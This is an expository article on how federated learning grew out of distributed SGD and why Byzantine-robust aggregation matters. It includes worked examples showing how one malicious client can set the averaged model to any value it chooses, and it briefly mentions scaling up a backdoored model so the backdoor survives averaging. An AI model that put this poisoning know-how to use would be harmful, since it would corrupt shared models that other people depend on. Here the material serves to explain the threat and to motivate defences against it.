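# From distributed SGD to federated learning, and why Byzantine defences carry over

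## Background on training one model with many machines

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners, such as hospitals or the users of a phone keyboard. Each participant trains the model on its own data and sends the changes to a central server, which averages them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017) and built it on distributed stochastic gradient descent (distributed SGD), in which a server averages the contributions of many machines inside a data centre. In both methods, one participant that sends false values can steer the average. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, and they designed the first robust replacements for the average with data-centre training in mind.

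### Loss, gradient and the SGD step

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. Write w for the whole list of them. The loss F(x; w) measures how wrong the model is on one training example x, and the loss on a dataset of m examples is the average

f(w) = (1/m) · [F(x₁; w) + … + F(xₘ; w)].

Training means searching for a w that makes the loss f(w) small. The gradient ∇f(w) is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Moving w a small distance in the direction opposite to the gradient therefore lowers the loss.

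A model with a single parameter w might predict y as wx, with squared error as its loss. At w = 1, an example with x = 2 and y = 6 gives a prediction of 2 and a loss of 16. The gradient is 2x(wx − y) = −16, so the loss falls as w grows. Subtracting 0.05 times the gradient from w raises it to 1.8 and lowers the loss on the same example to 5.76.

The exact gradient requires a pass over the entire dataset for every step, which is far too slow with millions of examples. SGD draws a small random sample instead, the minibatch, and averages the gradients of its B examples into an estimate g. It then takes the step

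w ← w − ηg,

where η, the learning rate, scales the step. The next step uses a fresh minibatch. Any single g is noisy, but because the sample is random its expected value equals ∇f(w), which is what statisticians mean by an unbiased estimate.

### One synchronous round

SGD is sequential, since each step starts from the w that the previous step produced. What several machines can share is the work inside a step. In synchronous distributed SGD there are n workers, the machines that compute gradients, and a parameter server, which holds the current w. They repeat this round:

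1. The server sends w to every worker.
2. Worker i draws its own minibatch of B examples and computes a gradient gᵢ.
3. Each worker sends its gradient to the server.
4. The server waits for all of them and computes the average ḡ = (1/n)(g₁ + … + gₙ).
5. The server takes the step w ← w − ηḡ.

The algorithm is unchanged except for where the arithmetic happens. *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2016) points out that the result is true minibatch SGD, with a batch as large as all the workers' minibatches combined.

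Adding workers makes the averaged gradient less noisy. Write each worker's gradient as the true one plus an error, gᵢ = ∇f(w) + eᵢ. Suppose each error is zero on average, has expected squared length σ², and is independent of the other workers' errors. The server's average then differs from the true gradient by (1/n)(e₁ + … + eₙ). The squared length of this error is the sum of n terms ‖eᵢ‖² and the cross products eᵢ·eⱼ, all divided by n². Because the errors are independent and zero on average, every cross product is zero in expectation, which leaves nσ²/n², or σ²/n. A hundred workers divide the variance of the noise by a hundred and the typical size of the error by ten.

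The argument holds only if all the workers estimate the same gradient and their errors are unrelated. A worker whose data differ systematically from the others' violates the first condition, and a worker that sends arbitrary values can violate both.

In practice, less noise means fewer steps. When Chen and colleagues trained Inception, an image-classification network, using gradients from 100 workers instead of 50 nearly halved the number of steps needed, from about 137,500 to 76,200.

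### From DistBelief back to synchronous training

The mathematics of splitting an optimisation problem among several computers is decades old (Vicente, Soares and Jakovetić, 2025, *Modular Federated Learning*). Its use for large neural networks owes a lot to DistBelief, Google's software for training on clusters of thousands of machines, which Dean, Corrado and colleagues (2012) presented in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*. DistBelief could split one large model across different machines. It could also run many copies of the model at once, each on its own portion of the data, and this second kind of parallelism led to federated learning.

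In Downpour SGD, DistBelief's asynchronous training method, the copies of the model did not wait for one another. Each copy fetched the current parameters, computed a gradient on a minibatch and sent it to the parameter server, which applied it immediately. The server was itself a group of machines, each of which stored and updated an equal share of the parameters. Dean and colleagues used the method to train an image model with 1.7 billion parameters. To reduce traffic, a copy could also exchange values with the server only every few steps, training on its own version of the parameters in between and then sending the sum of its gradients. They kept the interval at one step in their experiments for simplicity, so they did not test this option, but it is recognisably an early form of the local steps in federated learning.

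Two years later Li, Andersen and colleagues, in *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with the Parameter Server*, turned the server into a general open-source system. A worker computes a gradient, pushes it to the servers and pulls back the new parameters, and the algorithm designer chooses how closely the workers must be synchronised. The system also lets a worker hold only the parameters that its own data use. On a sparse advertising dataset with 100 workers, each worker held 7.8% of the parameters.

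The drawback of asynchrony is that other workers have usually changed w by the time a worker's gradient reaches the server. The gradient is then stale, and its staleness is the number of updates made since the worker read w. In a run with 40 workers, Chen and colleagues recorded a mean staleness of about 14.5 updates in the top layer of a network and 39 in the bottom layer. They also simulated staleness by training a small digit-recognition network with old gradients. The best test error rose from 0.36% with fresh gradients to 0.47% at an average staleness of 20 updates and 0.79% at 50, and training became much less stable.

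The usual objection to synchronous rounds was that every machine has to wait for the slowest one, but very few machines caused the delay. In a run with 100 workers, the 98th gradient reached the server within two seconds in 80% of the rounds, and the last one in only 30%. The longest wait was 310 seconds. So Chen and colleagues added a few backup workers and had the server move on once it had enough gradients for the round, dropping the late ones. They estimated that a cluster of 100 machines would run fastest if the server waited for 96 and ignored 4.

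With this change, synchronous training beat asynchronous training on Inception by about half a percentage point of test precision. It finished 6 hours sooner with 106 workers and 18 hours sooner with 212, but 3 hours later with 53. McMahan and colleagues cited these experiments when they chose large-batch synchronous SGD as the data-centre baseline to compare with federated learning.

### Averaging whole models

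Another method developed alongside gradient averaging. Each machine trains a complete model by itself for a while, and then the models' parameters are averaged.

The simplest version averages the machines' models once, at the end of training. *Parallelized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2010) analysed this method for convex losses, which have no separate local minima for different machines to end up in. The examples are distributed at random, each machine runs SGD on its share, and the resulting models are averaged. Because all the machines draw from the same distribution, they approach the same limit, and averaging reduces the variance around it. Averaging does not reduce bias, meaning any error the machines share.

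A single average can also fail outright. McDonald, Hall and Mann (2010) showed this in *Distributed Training Strategies for the Structured Perceptron*, using a classifier for language tasks such as finding names in text. They built a four-example dataset that one model can classify perfectly, split it between two machines, and proved that no weighted average of the two resulting models gets every example right. Their remedy was to average repeatedly. Each machine makes one pass over its share of the data, the system averages the parameters and sends the average back, and every machine resumes from there. With the data in ten parts, this matched or beat training on all the data on one machine. On the name-finding task, the basic version of the classifier scored 87.9 on the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, compared with 85.8 when trained on one machine.

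The losses of deep networks have many separate valleys, and in 2012 Dean and colleagues still listed it as unknown whether parameter averaging would work for them. Povey, Zhang and Khudanpur (2014) tried it for speech recognition in *Parallel training of DNNs with Natural Gradient and Parameter Averaging*. Each machine processed about 400,000 samples between averages, which took a minute or two. Training sped up in proportion to the number of GPUs, up to about four or eight. The method worked well only with a refined form of SGD that they had developed, and they offered no theory of why it worked.

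Povey and colleagues also explained why they averaged the machines' changes instead of adding them. Suppose four machines start with the same value of some parameter, and each nearly reaches the best value alone. Adding their four changes would move the parameter past the best value, leaving it almost three times as far away as it started. Averaging avoids this but divides each machine's contribution by the number of machines, n, so Povey and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion to n.

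Zhang, Choromanska and LeCun (2014), in *Deep learning with Elastic Averaging SGD*, tied the models together more loosely. Every worker keeps its own parameters wᵢ, and the server keeps a centre c. In the synchronous version each worker's step has an extra term that pulls it towards the centre, while the workers pull the centre towards themselves:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − ηgᵢ − α(wᵢ − c)

c ← c + α · [(w₁ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)]

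The constant α sets the strength of the pull. The experiments used the asynchronous version, in which a worker contacts the server only once every τ steps. One experiment compared τ = 1, 4, 16 and 64 on a small image dataset with four workers. Downpour SGD became highly unstable at 16 and 64. Elastic averaging tended to reach a better test error as τ grew, so training independently for longer did no harm in this experiment.

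### What these systems took for granted

Nearly all of this work assumed that one company or laboratory controlled the machines, had already collected the data, and could copy any example to any machine. This held even when the data were personal, as when Zinkevich and colleagues tested their method on a proprietary dataset from a major email system.

A single owner can also shuffle the data. Zinkevich and colleagues partitioned theirs at random, Povey and colleagues gave each machine a different randomised subset, and Zhang and colleagues assumed that every worker could sample the entire dataset. Random assignment makes the loss on each worker's share equal, in expectation, to the loss on the whole, and the σ²/n calculation relies on this. Statisticians call this assumption IID (independent and identically distributed). McDonald and colleagues are a partial exception, because their convergence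 proof holds for any division of the examples, provided some model classifies all of them correctly.

These systems ran on fast networks. Synchronous SGD sends a vector as large as the model to and from every worker in every round, and at four bytes per parameter, the 1.7-billion-parameter model takes up almost 7 gigabytes. Zhang and colleagues used a cluster with InfiniBand, a high-speed interconnect. Averaging whole models less often reduced the traffic, but McMahan and colleagues noted that earlier studies of this approach had used at most 16 workers, also on fast networks.

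The last assumption was that a machine either works or stops. Li and colleagues had good reason to plan for machines stopping. In three months of logs from a cluster at a large internet company, 7.8% of jobs that used around 100 machine-hours failed, as did 24.7% of jobs that used around 10,000, mostly because other jobs displaced them or machines disappeared. Their system recovers from the loss of a machine within a second. DistBelief similarly tolerated copies of the model that went offline or restarted at random. None of these measures checks whether a gradient is correct. In the backup-worker scheme, the server compares a gradient's round number with the current round and discards late gradients, but it never examines their values. Povey and colleagues did cap how far the parameters could move on one minibatch, but each machine applied the cap within its own SGD procedure, to stop training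 from diverging.

### Crash faults and Byzantine faults

A machine with a crash fault works correctly until it stops responding. A Byzantine fault can cause any behaviour, so a crash is a special case of it. A Byzantine machine may send random numbers because of a bad memory chip, or plausible but false ones because an attacker controls it, and it may coordinate with other faulty machines. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, rank Byzantine faults among the hardest to guard against because an adversary can take over a machine undetected.

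The idea comes from research on reliable computers. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that three processors cannot tolerate even one fault of this kind, though engineers had generally assumed they could. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which recast the problem as a story about generals camped around a city. They must agree on a plan by messenger, but some of them are traitors, who "may do anything they wish". Suppose there are three generals, a commander and two lieutenants. If the commander orders one lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander said "retreat", the first lieutenant cannot tell which of the two is lying. In general, without unforgeable signatures on messages, the loyal generals can reach agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds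 of the total.

That limit does not carry over directly to distributed SGD. It arises because a traitor can send different generals different versions of the same message, whereas in a synchronous round every worker sends its gradient to one server, which alone computes the new model. If the server is honest, agreement is automatic. But Lamport and colleagues also require that a few traitors must not lead the loyal generals into a bad plan, and that problem remains. They found this requirement hard to formalise because it requires defining a bad plan, and they suggested combining the generals' opinions by a robust method such as a majority vote. Counting votes does not help with gradients, because a gradient is a list of perhaps millions of real numbers on which even honest workers never quite agree.

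Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, stated the problem for SGD in the form that later work adopted. Up to f of the n workers are Byzantine. The honest workers send independent, unbiased estimates of the same gradient. The Byzantine workers can collude and know everything, including the other workers' vectors and the rule the server uses to combine them. The server is reliable. Blanchard and colleagues wrote that distributed machine-learning frameworks had until then "largely ignored" such failures.

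## How federated learning was derived from distributed SGD, 2015 to 2017

Researchers at Google had begun to move distributed SGD from the data centre to phones before Blanchard and colleagues stated the Byzantine problem. In *Federated Optimization*, Konečný, McMahan and Ramage (2015) asked how to train one model, for instance to predict the next word someone will type, when every example stays on the device that produced it. They called this problem federated optimization.

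### The same loss under new conditions

The loss itself did not change. Suppose n clients hold m examples between them, client i holds mᵢ of these, and fᵢ(w) is its average loss on them. Then

f(w) = (m₁/m) · f₁(w) + … + (mₙ/m) · fₙ(w)

is the average loss over all m examples, just as if they lay on one machine.

Most earlier methods for reducing communication assumed that there were far fewer machines than examples on each machine, that every machine held a random sample of the data and, typically, that each held the same number of examples. Phones break all of these assumptions. A service may have more users than the average user has examples, some users produce vastly more data than others, and each person's data reflect that person's habits. Konečný and colleagues called such data non-IID, and the differences between clients are also known as heterogeneity. A longer paper with the same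 main title, *Federated Optimization* (Konečný, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), acknowledged that data centres often violate the random-sample assumption too, because one machine may hold data from a single period or region. A data centre can reshuffle its data to correct this, which is impossible when the data never leave the phones.

Communication also becomes far more limited. A phone should send data only while charging and on wi-fi, so Konečný and colleagues supposed a realistic system might manage one round a day. Computation on the device between rounds is a negligible burden by comparison, so they aimed to minimise only the number of rounds.

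Konečný (2017), in *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning*, put the trade-off into a formula:

total time = number of rounds × (c + T)

where c is the time for one exchange with the server and T the time for the computation in between. SGD takes a huge number of very quick steps, so it suffers badly when c is large. McMahan and colleagues mention an experiment that trained a digit-recognition network for 50,000 steps. At one round a day, that would take 137 years.

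The obvious remedy is to do more work in each round, but this has diminishing returns. Konečný analysed a family of methods in which every machine solves a local subproblem to a relative accuracy Θ, where Θ = 1 means no progress and Θ = 0 means an exact solution. For strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum, the bound on the number of rounds is proportional to 1/(1 − Θ). Solving each subproblem exactly instead of to Θ = 1/2 therefore only halves the bound, however much extra computation it takes.

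In 2015 Konečný and colleagues tested their own algorithm against existing methods on public posts by 10,000 authors on a social network. Each author represented one device and had between 75 and 9,000 posts. The task was to predict whether a post would get at least one comment. Two existing methods designed to reduce communication diverged, and a third converged more slowly than plain distributed gradient descent. The new algorithm reached the optimum in very few rounds and did only slightly worse than in a control run with the posts shuffled randomly among the devices.

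That algorithm already worked much like later federated learning. Each device copied the server's parameters, took many small steps on its own examples and returned the change, and the server combined the changes. But every local step also included a correction based on the gradient over everyone's data, which all the devices first had to compute together. Konečný and colleagues used logistic regression, whose loss is convex, and left deep learning to later work.

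### From averaged gradients to averaged models

McMahan and colleagues addressed deep networks in a paper first released in 2016 as *Federated Learning of Deep Networks using Model Averaging*. They derived their algorithm from large-batch synchronous SGD in two short steps.

Their baseline, FederatedSGD or FedSGD, is the synchronous round of distributed SGD with clients in place of workers. The server picks a random fraction C of the clients for each round, and each of them computes the gradient gᵢ of its loss over all its own data. When every client takes part, the server's step is

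w ← w − η · [(m₁/m)g₁ + … + (mₙ/m)gₙ].

The average is weighted because clients hold different amounts of data. The fraction C sets the batch size, and C = 1 gives ordinary gradient descent on the whole dataset. With heterogeneous data, one client's gradient may be a poor estimate of ∇f(w). McMahan and colleagues rely on choosing clients at random to keep the averaged gradient correct in expectation.

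The first step is pure algebra. Since the weights add up to one, the server gets exactly the same w if each client takes the gradient step itself and the server averages the resulting models:

wᵢ ← w − ηgᵢ

w ← (m₁/m)w₁ + … + (mₙ/m)wₙ

The second change alters the algorithm itself. Once the clients update the model themselves, they can take several steps before the server averages, which gives FederatedAveraging, or FedAvg. Two more settings control the local work. E is the number of passes each client makes over its data per round, and B is its minibatch size. A client with mᵢ examples therefore takes E · mᵢ/B local steps. For example, 600 examples with E = 5 and B = 10 give 300 steps per exchange with the server. McMahan and colleagues write B = ∞ when a client uses all its data as one batch, so FedAvg with E = 1 and B = ∞ is FedSGD.

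The 2026 thesis *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* presents FedAvg as gradient descent with three additions: client sampling, minibatches and local training.

The server can also average the clients' changes to the model instead of their models. If client i returns wᵢ, its update is Δᵢ = wᵢ − w, and averaging the models is the same as adding the average update to w. After one local step, Δᵢ is −ηgᵢ. After several, it is −η times the sum of the gradients the client computed, each at a slightly different w. When the server treats this update as a gradient, the update is called a pseudo-gradient. Whether clients take one step or several, the server receives one vector from each, with one entry per model parameter.

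### An example with two clients

A model with one parameter shows where the two algorithms part. Let two clients with equal amounts of data have the losses

f₁(w) = w²/2 and f₂(w) = 3(w − 4)²/2.

Client 1's loss is lowest at w = 0 and client 2's at w = 4. Their gradients are w and 3(w − 4). These cancel at w = 3, which minimises the average loss. The minimum is closer to 4 than to 0 because client 2's loss is steeper.

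At w = 0, the two clients' gradients are 0 and −12, which average to −6. With a learning rate of 0.1, FedSGD moves w to 0.6. If each client takes the step itself, client 1 stays at 0 and client 2 moves to 1.2, so the average of their models is again 0.6.

If each client instead takes two steps before the server averages, client 1 stays at its own minimum. Client 2 moves to 1.2, where its gradient is −8.4, and then to 2.04. The average is 1.02. Two rounds of FedSGD would have reached 1.08, using the same number of gradients but twice as many exchanges. The results differ because the FedAvg clients compute their second gradients at different points, 0 and 1.2, whereas the FedSGD clients both compute them at 0.6.

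This gap does not disappear with more training. Each round of two-step FedAvg replaces w with 0.65w + 1.02, so w converges to about 2.91 instead of the true minimum at 3. At about 2.91, client 1's two gradients add up to 5.54 and client 2's add up to −5.54, so their updates cancel.

Pathak and Wainwright (2020), in *FedSplit*, proved that this happens in general. With more than one local step, the algorithm settles at a point w where the gradients along the clients' local paths sum to zero, but the gradients at w itself usually do not. Their proof uses exact gradients, so gradient noise is not the cause. The problem disappears if all the clients' losses have their minimum at the same point, but Pathak and Wainwright remark that such clients would have little reason to train together.

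For quadratic losses like these, *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (Patel, 2025) gives the resting point as an average of the clients' own minima, in which client i has the weight 1 − (1 − ηaᵢ)ᴷ. Here η is the learning rate, K is the number of local steps, and aᵢ is the curvature of the client's loss, 1 and 3 in the example. Two local steps give weights of 0.19 and 0.51, a ratio of about 1 to 2.7, when the correct ratio is 1 to 3. As K grows, both weights approach 1, so the steeper loss has less extra influence. Ten local steps bring the resting point down to 2.39, and in the limit it is 2, halfway between the clients' minima. A smaller learning rate brings the weights closer to the correct ratio, and at 0.01 two-step FedAvg settles at 2.99. When all the curvatures are equal, the resting point is correct however far apart the minima are.

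Heterogeneity among clients is the only source of this error when the losses are quadratic, according to *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging and Federated Richardson-Romberg* (2024). For other losses, noise in the minibatch gradients can move the point where training settles away from the minimum, even if all the clients have the same loss.

FedAvg is still attractive because it gets close to the true minimum quickly. In the example, it closes 35% of the distance to its resting point in each round, compared with 20% for FedSGD. Starting from 0, FedAvg is nearer to the true minimum until FedSGD overtakes it in round 16. If a round takes a day, a slightly wrong answer two weeks earlier may be preferable. McMahan and colleagues suggested that it may help to reduce the local work as training converges, which would shrink the error when it starts to matter.

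### Why the clients must start from the same model

The losses in the example are convex. For deep networks, averaging parameters could produce an arbitrarily bad model, although earlier work on speech recognition had made it work with data-centre machines. McMahan and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained two copies of a network, each on its own 600 images, until both began to overfit. Then they mixed the parameters in 50 different proportions and measured the loss of each mixture on the full training set.

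Averaging the two copies gave a bad model if they had started from different random parameters. The average had a much lower loss on the full training set than either copy alone when both had started from the same random parameters.

FedAvg meets this condition because every client in a round starts from the w that the server has just sent. But McMahan and colleagues tested averaging on two sets of 600 images from the same distribution, so their test did not show whether it would work for clients with very different data.

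### The experiments

McMahan and colleagues simulated federated training on several tasks and counted the rounds needed to reach a target accuracy. They divided the MNIST images among 100 clients, either at random or so that most clients had only two of the ten digits. They made each speaking role in the works of Shakespeare a client, for a total of 1,146, and trained a recurrent network to predict the next character of text. They also split CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at random among 100 clients. The largest experiment used 10 million social-network posts from more than 500,000 authors and trained a network with almost 5 million parameters to predict the next word.

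For each task, this table gives the rounds for FedSGD and for the fastest FedAvg setting that McMahan and colleagues list:

| Task | Division of data | Target accuracy | FedSGD rounds | FedAvg rounds | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | Random | 99% | 626 | 18 | 35× |
| MNIST, convolutional network | Two digits per client | 99% | 483 | 173 | 2.8× |
| Shakespeare | Random | 54% | 2,488 | 192 | 13× |
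| Shakespeare | By role | 54% | 3,906 | 41 | 95× |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 80% | 3,750 | 280 | 13× |
| Social-network posts | By author | 10.5% | 820 | 35 | 23× |

The usual summary of these results, that FedAvg needs 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than FedSGD, fits every row except the two-digit split. McMahan and colleagues made that split deliberately extreme and were impressed that averaging helped at all, but several FedAvg settings did worse than FedSGD on it. With E = 5 and B = ∞, for example, FedAvg took 1,000 rounds, about twice as many as FedSGD.

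On the Shakespeare data, by contrast, the natural, uneven division by role gave a much larger speedup than the random one. McMahan and colleagues conjectured that the roles with many lines made long local training especially useful. The effect of heterogeneity on speed therefore depended on the task and on how the data differed.

More local work sometimes hurt training. At a fixed learning rate, the Shakespeare model could stall or diverge when clients made very many passes between averages. On the social-network posts, five passes did slightly worse than one. More clients per round helped, with diminishing returns. For a small fully connected network on the two-digit split, training took 3,275 rounds with one client per round, 664 with ten and 380 with all hundred. McMahan and colleagues used a tenth of the clients per round (C = 0.1) for most of the other experiments.

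FedAvg reduced the number of communication rounds but not the amount of computation. On CIFAR-10, for modest values of C and E, it made about as much progress per minibatch as ordinary SGD on pooled data. On randomly divided MNIST data, FedAvg reached 99.44% accuracy, while FedSGD levelled off at 99.22%. McMahan and colleagues speculated that averaging also discourages overfitting.

These were simulations with a fixed set of clients and carefully tuned learning rates. In *Federated Learning*, McMahan and Ramage (2017) announced that Google was testing the method on real phones in Gboard, its Android keyboard. The phones learned from whether users clicked on suggested searches, and trained only when idle, plugged in and on free wi-fi. Since the FedAvg server needs only the average update, Google was also developing secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals the combined update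 of hundreds or thousands of users but no individual one.

### A parallel origin in privacy research

The privacy researchers Shokri and Shmatikov (2015) had arrived at a similar design in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*. They were thinking of organisations such as hospitals, which may not be allowed to pool their records. They credited parallel SGD, including the work of Dean and colleagues, as their inspiration.

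In Shokri and Shmatikov's protocol, each participant downloads parameters from a parameter server, makes one pass of SGD over its own data, and computes how much each parameter has changed, a quantity also called the pseudo-gradient. It then uploads some of these changes, for instance the largest tenth, and the server adds them to the shared parameters. Shokri and Shmatikov called the changes gradients, and explained in a footnote that they were extending the term from a single minibatch to a whole pass over the data.

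Shokri and Shmatikov (2015) reported 99.14% accuracy on MNIST when participants shared 10% of their parameters, compared with 99.17% for training on pooled data and 93.16% for participants who trained alone. On photographs of house numbers, the corresponding accuracies were 93.12%, 92.99% and 81.82%.

Unlike in FedAvg, the participants need not work in synchronised rounds, and the server adds their changes instead of averaging them. The main experiments gave each participant a random 1% of the data, so they did not test the uneven, non-IID data that McMahan and colleagues considered essential to the federated problem.

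Both groups understood that an update can itself leak information. McMahan and colleagues gave the example of a simple model with one input per word, where the gradient over a user's data can reveal exactly which words the user typed. Shokri and Shmatikov limited the size of the values that participants uploaded and proposed adding random noise to them. These measures were meant to keep participants' data private, and neither group was trying to protect the model from the participants.

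### Data centre, cross-silo and cross-device

Federated learning began with phones, but the name soon covered collaborations between hospitals or banks as well. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, called training among a few organisations cross-silo and training among huge numbers of devices cross-device. This table condenses the comparison that Avent and colleagues drew with training in a data centre:

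| | Data centre | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Machines in one cluster | Organisations, or data centres in different regions | Phones and other small devices |
| Typical number | 1 to 1,000 | 2 to 100 | Up to 10 billion |
| Data | Central; the owner can shuffle them | Stay with each client; non-IID | Stay with each client; non-IID |
| Availability | Almost always | Almost always | Only a fraction at any time |
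| Usual bottleneck | Computation | Computation or communication | Often communication |
| Identity | Server can address each machine | Server can address each client | Server cannot address individual clients |
| Participation | Can join every round and keep information between rounds | Can join every round and keep information between rounds | Probably once per task, with nothing carried over |

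Cross-silo training resembles data-centre training in most respects except who holds the data. It also allows participants to hold different facts about the same people, which the settings in the other two columns do not need. For example, a bank and a shop in the same town might hold different facts about the customers they share. Such clients exchange intermediate results instead of complete model updates, so FedAvg does not apply to them directly.

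Cross-device training differs more from distributed SGD. Avent and colleagues give typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round, drawn from a population of at least a million, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. They expect 5% or more of the devices in a round to drop out, because a battery runs low or the owner picks up the phone. Since a given phone will probably take part only once, the server usually has no earlier updates from that phone to compare with the new one.

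McMahan and colleagues knew that phones would be harder to manage than their simulations. They warned that users add and delete data during training, and that a phone's availability may be related to its contents, since American and British English speakers tend to charge their phones at different hours. They also warned of clients that "never respond or send corrupted updates". They called all of these issues "beyond the scope of the current work", and the FedAvg server uses every model it receives without checking it.

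## The weakness that both inherit from averaging

A client that sends a corrupted model to a FedAvg server can choose the result of the average. Blanchard and colleagues proved the corresponding fact about distributed SGD in March 2017, using one line of algebra.

### One worker can set the average

Suppose the server multiplies each worker's vector by a fixed non-zero weight and adds the results:

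F = λ₁g₁ + … + λₙgₙ.

This is a linear rule, and the plain average is the case where every weight is 1/n. Let worker n be Byzantine, and let U be whatever vector it wants the server to end up with. It sends

gₙ = (1/λₙ) · [U − λ₁g₁ − … − λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁].

The server multiplies this by λₙ and adds the honest workers' terms, which cancel, so F = U. The argument holds for any number of workers, any honest gradients and any U.

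Suppose five workers train a model with two parameters. The four honest gradients are (2, 1), (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 0), which add up to (8, 4) and have the mean (2, 1). To make the server use (−2, −1), which would increase the loss instead of reducing it, the fifth worker sends 5 · (−2, −1) − (8, 4) = (−18, −9). The average of all five is then (−2, −1).

Extra honest workers only force the attacker to send a longer vector. To reverse the honest mean in this way, the false vector must be 2n − 1 times as long as that mean, which is 9 times with five workers and 199 times with a hundred. Such a vector would be easy to spot, but a server that only averages does not check for it. Blanchard and colleagues remark that the server could cancel the attack by giving the Byzantine worker a weight of zero, if it knew which worker that was. Averaging a random subset of the gradients does not solve the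 problem either, because, as Chen, Su and Xu explain in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017), they assume that a Byzantine machine may know the server's random choices.

The formula for gₙ uses the other workers' gradients, which a real attacker would have to guess. With plain averaging, an error in the guessed total shifts the result by only that error divided by n. An attacker who only wants to disrupt training can skip the guess and send an enormous vector. *Power to the Clients* (Alipour and Amiri, 2025) shows that one client that knows only the broadcast models and the learning rate can erase all the other clients' contributions except those from the last round.

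### The same algebra in FedAvg

The proof does not require the vectors to be gradients. A FedAvg server computes (m₁/m)w₁ + … + (mₙ/m)wₙ, which is a linear rule with weights mᵢ/m, applied to whole models. One client can therefore replace the shared model with a model of its choice.

In the earlier example with two clients, two local steps from w = 0 gave the models 0 and 2.04, and the server averaged them to 1.02. If client 1 is Byzantine and wants the shared model to be −5, it sends −12.04 instead of 0, because the average of −12.04 and 2.04 is −5. If the server averages the clients' changes instead of their models, the attacker gets the same result by sending −12.04 minus the current w.

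A Byzantine worker in distributed SGD has the same power, since choosing the averaged gradient also determines the next w. In FedAvg, the attacker can train the model it wants in advance, such as one with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that leaves ordinary accuracy intact), and scale it up so that it survives the averaging.

### Why copying the work does not help

The classical protection against faulty computers is replication, in which several machines perform the same computation and the majority's answer is accepted. Blanchard and colleagues considered two ways to apply it to SGD. In the first, all the workers process the same data, but then every worker has to be sent that data, and n machines do the work of one. In the second, the workers process different data and agree on how to change the parameters. But a Byzantine worker might have proposed the change, and the others cannot tell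 whether it came from a correct computation on real data.

In the simpler of the two schemes in *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018), the server divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1 and gives everyone in a group the same examples. Honest members of a group return identical vectors, and at most f members are attackers, so the correct vector always wins a majority vote. The server adds the winning vectors and gets exactly the sum it would have had without attackers. *DRACO* also proves that any scheme with this guarantee must compute each gradient at least 2f + 1 times on average.

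With 100 workers and f = 1, this means computing everything three times, so the cluster does the useful work of about 33 machines. With f = 10, it does the work of fewer than five. That redundancy may be acceptable in a data centre with a few bad machines. Training with DRACO was often several times faster than training with the geometric median, which generalises the ordinary median to vectors.

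Federated learning rules out replication for a different reason. The server would have to give the same examples to several clients, but the examples may not leave the client that owns them. Two honest phones with different messages will return different vectors, so the server has no matching answers to count. Avent and colleagues observed that defences based on redundancy generally assume the server can read the data or shuffle them among the workers. Such defences can also increase communication.

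### From stalled processes to reprogrammed phones

In March 2017, Blanchard and colleagues gave stalled processes and biases in how the samples are distributed among the machines as examples of Byzantine failures, neither of which needs an attacker. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), a later version of the work from that December, added software bugs, network delays and attackers "trying to compromise the entire system".

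In May 2017, Chen, Su and Xu started from federated learning and Google's tests of it on the Gboard keyboard. They argued that the system's architecture, its hardware and constant monitoring protect training inside a cloud, but not on a data owner's device, which an outside attacker can easily reprogram and control completely. *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning* (Su and Xu, 2019) later called such participants "external workers", over whom the organisation training the model has no administrative power.

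Although their motives differed, the two groups formulated nearly the same mathematical problem. One difference is that in Chen, Su and Xu's version, the attacker can control a different set of machines in each round.

Blanchard and colleagues assumed that the server knows f, because it can estimate f from statistics on past failures. This is sensible for predicting breakdowns, but an attacker can choose to take over more phones than past failures would suggest. The biased samples on their list also fit federated learning badly, because honest clients normally differ in this way.

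### What outsiders can do

The table compares where the two kinds of training are exposed.

| | Distributed SGD in a data centre | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|
| Vector sent to the server | Can be anything | Can be anything |
| Server | Assumed honest | Assumed honest |
| Who controls the participants | The operator | Phone owners or other organisations |
| Training data | The operator can inspect and reassign them | The server never sees them |
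| Who receives the current model | The operator's machines | Every client in the round |
| Who can add participants | The operator | Possibly anyone with a device or an account |

A dishonest server could ruin the model in either setting. Blanchard and colleagues suggest replicating the server itself, and Avent and colleagues leave the problem aside because it looks much the same in both settings.

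Avent and colleagues classify attackers by what they can alter, whether they can see the model, whether they can collude, how often they take part, and whether they can adapt during training. Federated learning makes most of these capabilities easier to obtain. The server sends the parameters w to every client for local training, so an attacker can usually read them, or at least an old copy from a round that one of its devices joined. An attacker with the models from two successive rounds can subtract one from the other to get the average update of all the clients, though not any client's individual update.

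Clients can collude across rounds, because a phone that has already taken part can pass information to one that the server selects later. Someone who supplies poisoned data to a data centre usually has to do so once, before training starts, whereas a federated client that takes part repeatedly can watch the model change and adjust its attack.

Avent and colleagues judged that an attacker with a single client could have an enormous effect in cross-silo training, where it can join every round, but might be insignificant among phones. Their judgement about phones understates the risk under plain averaging, since one phone can set the model to anything in the round it joins. However, it doesn't control the following rounds, when honest clients may undo the damage.

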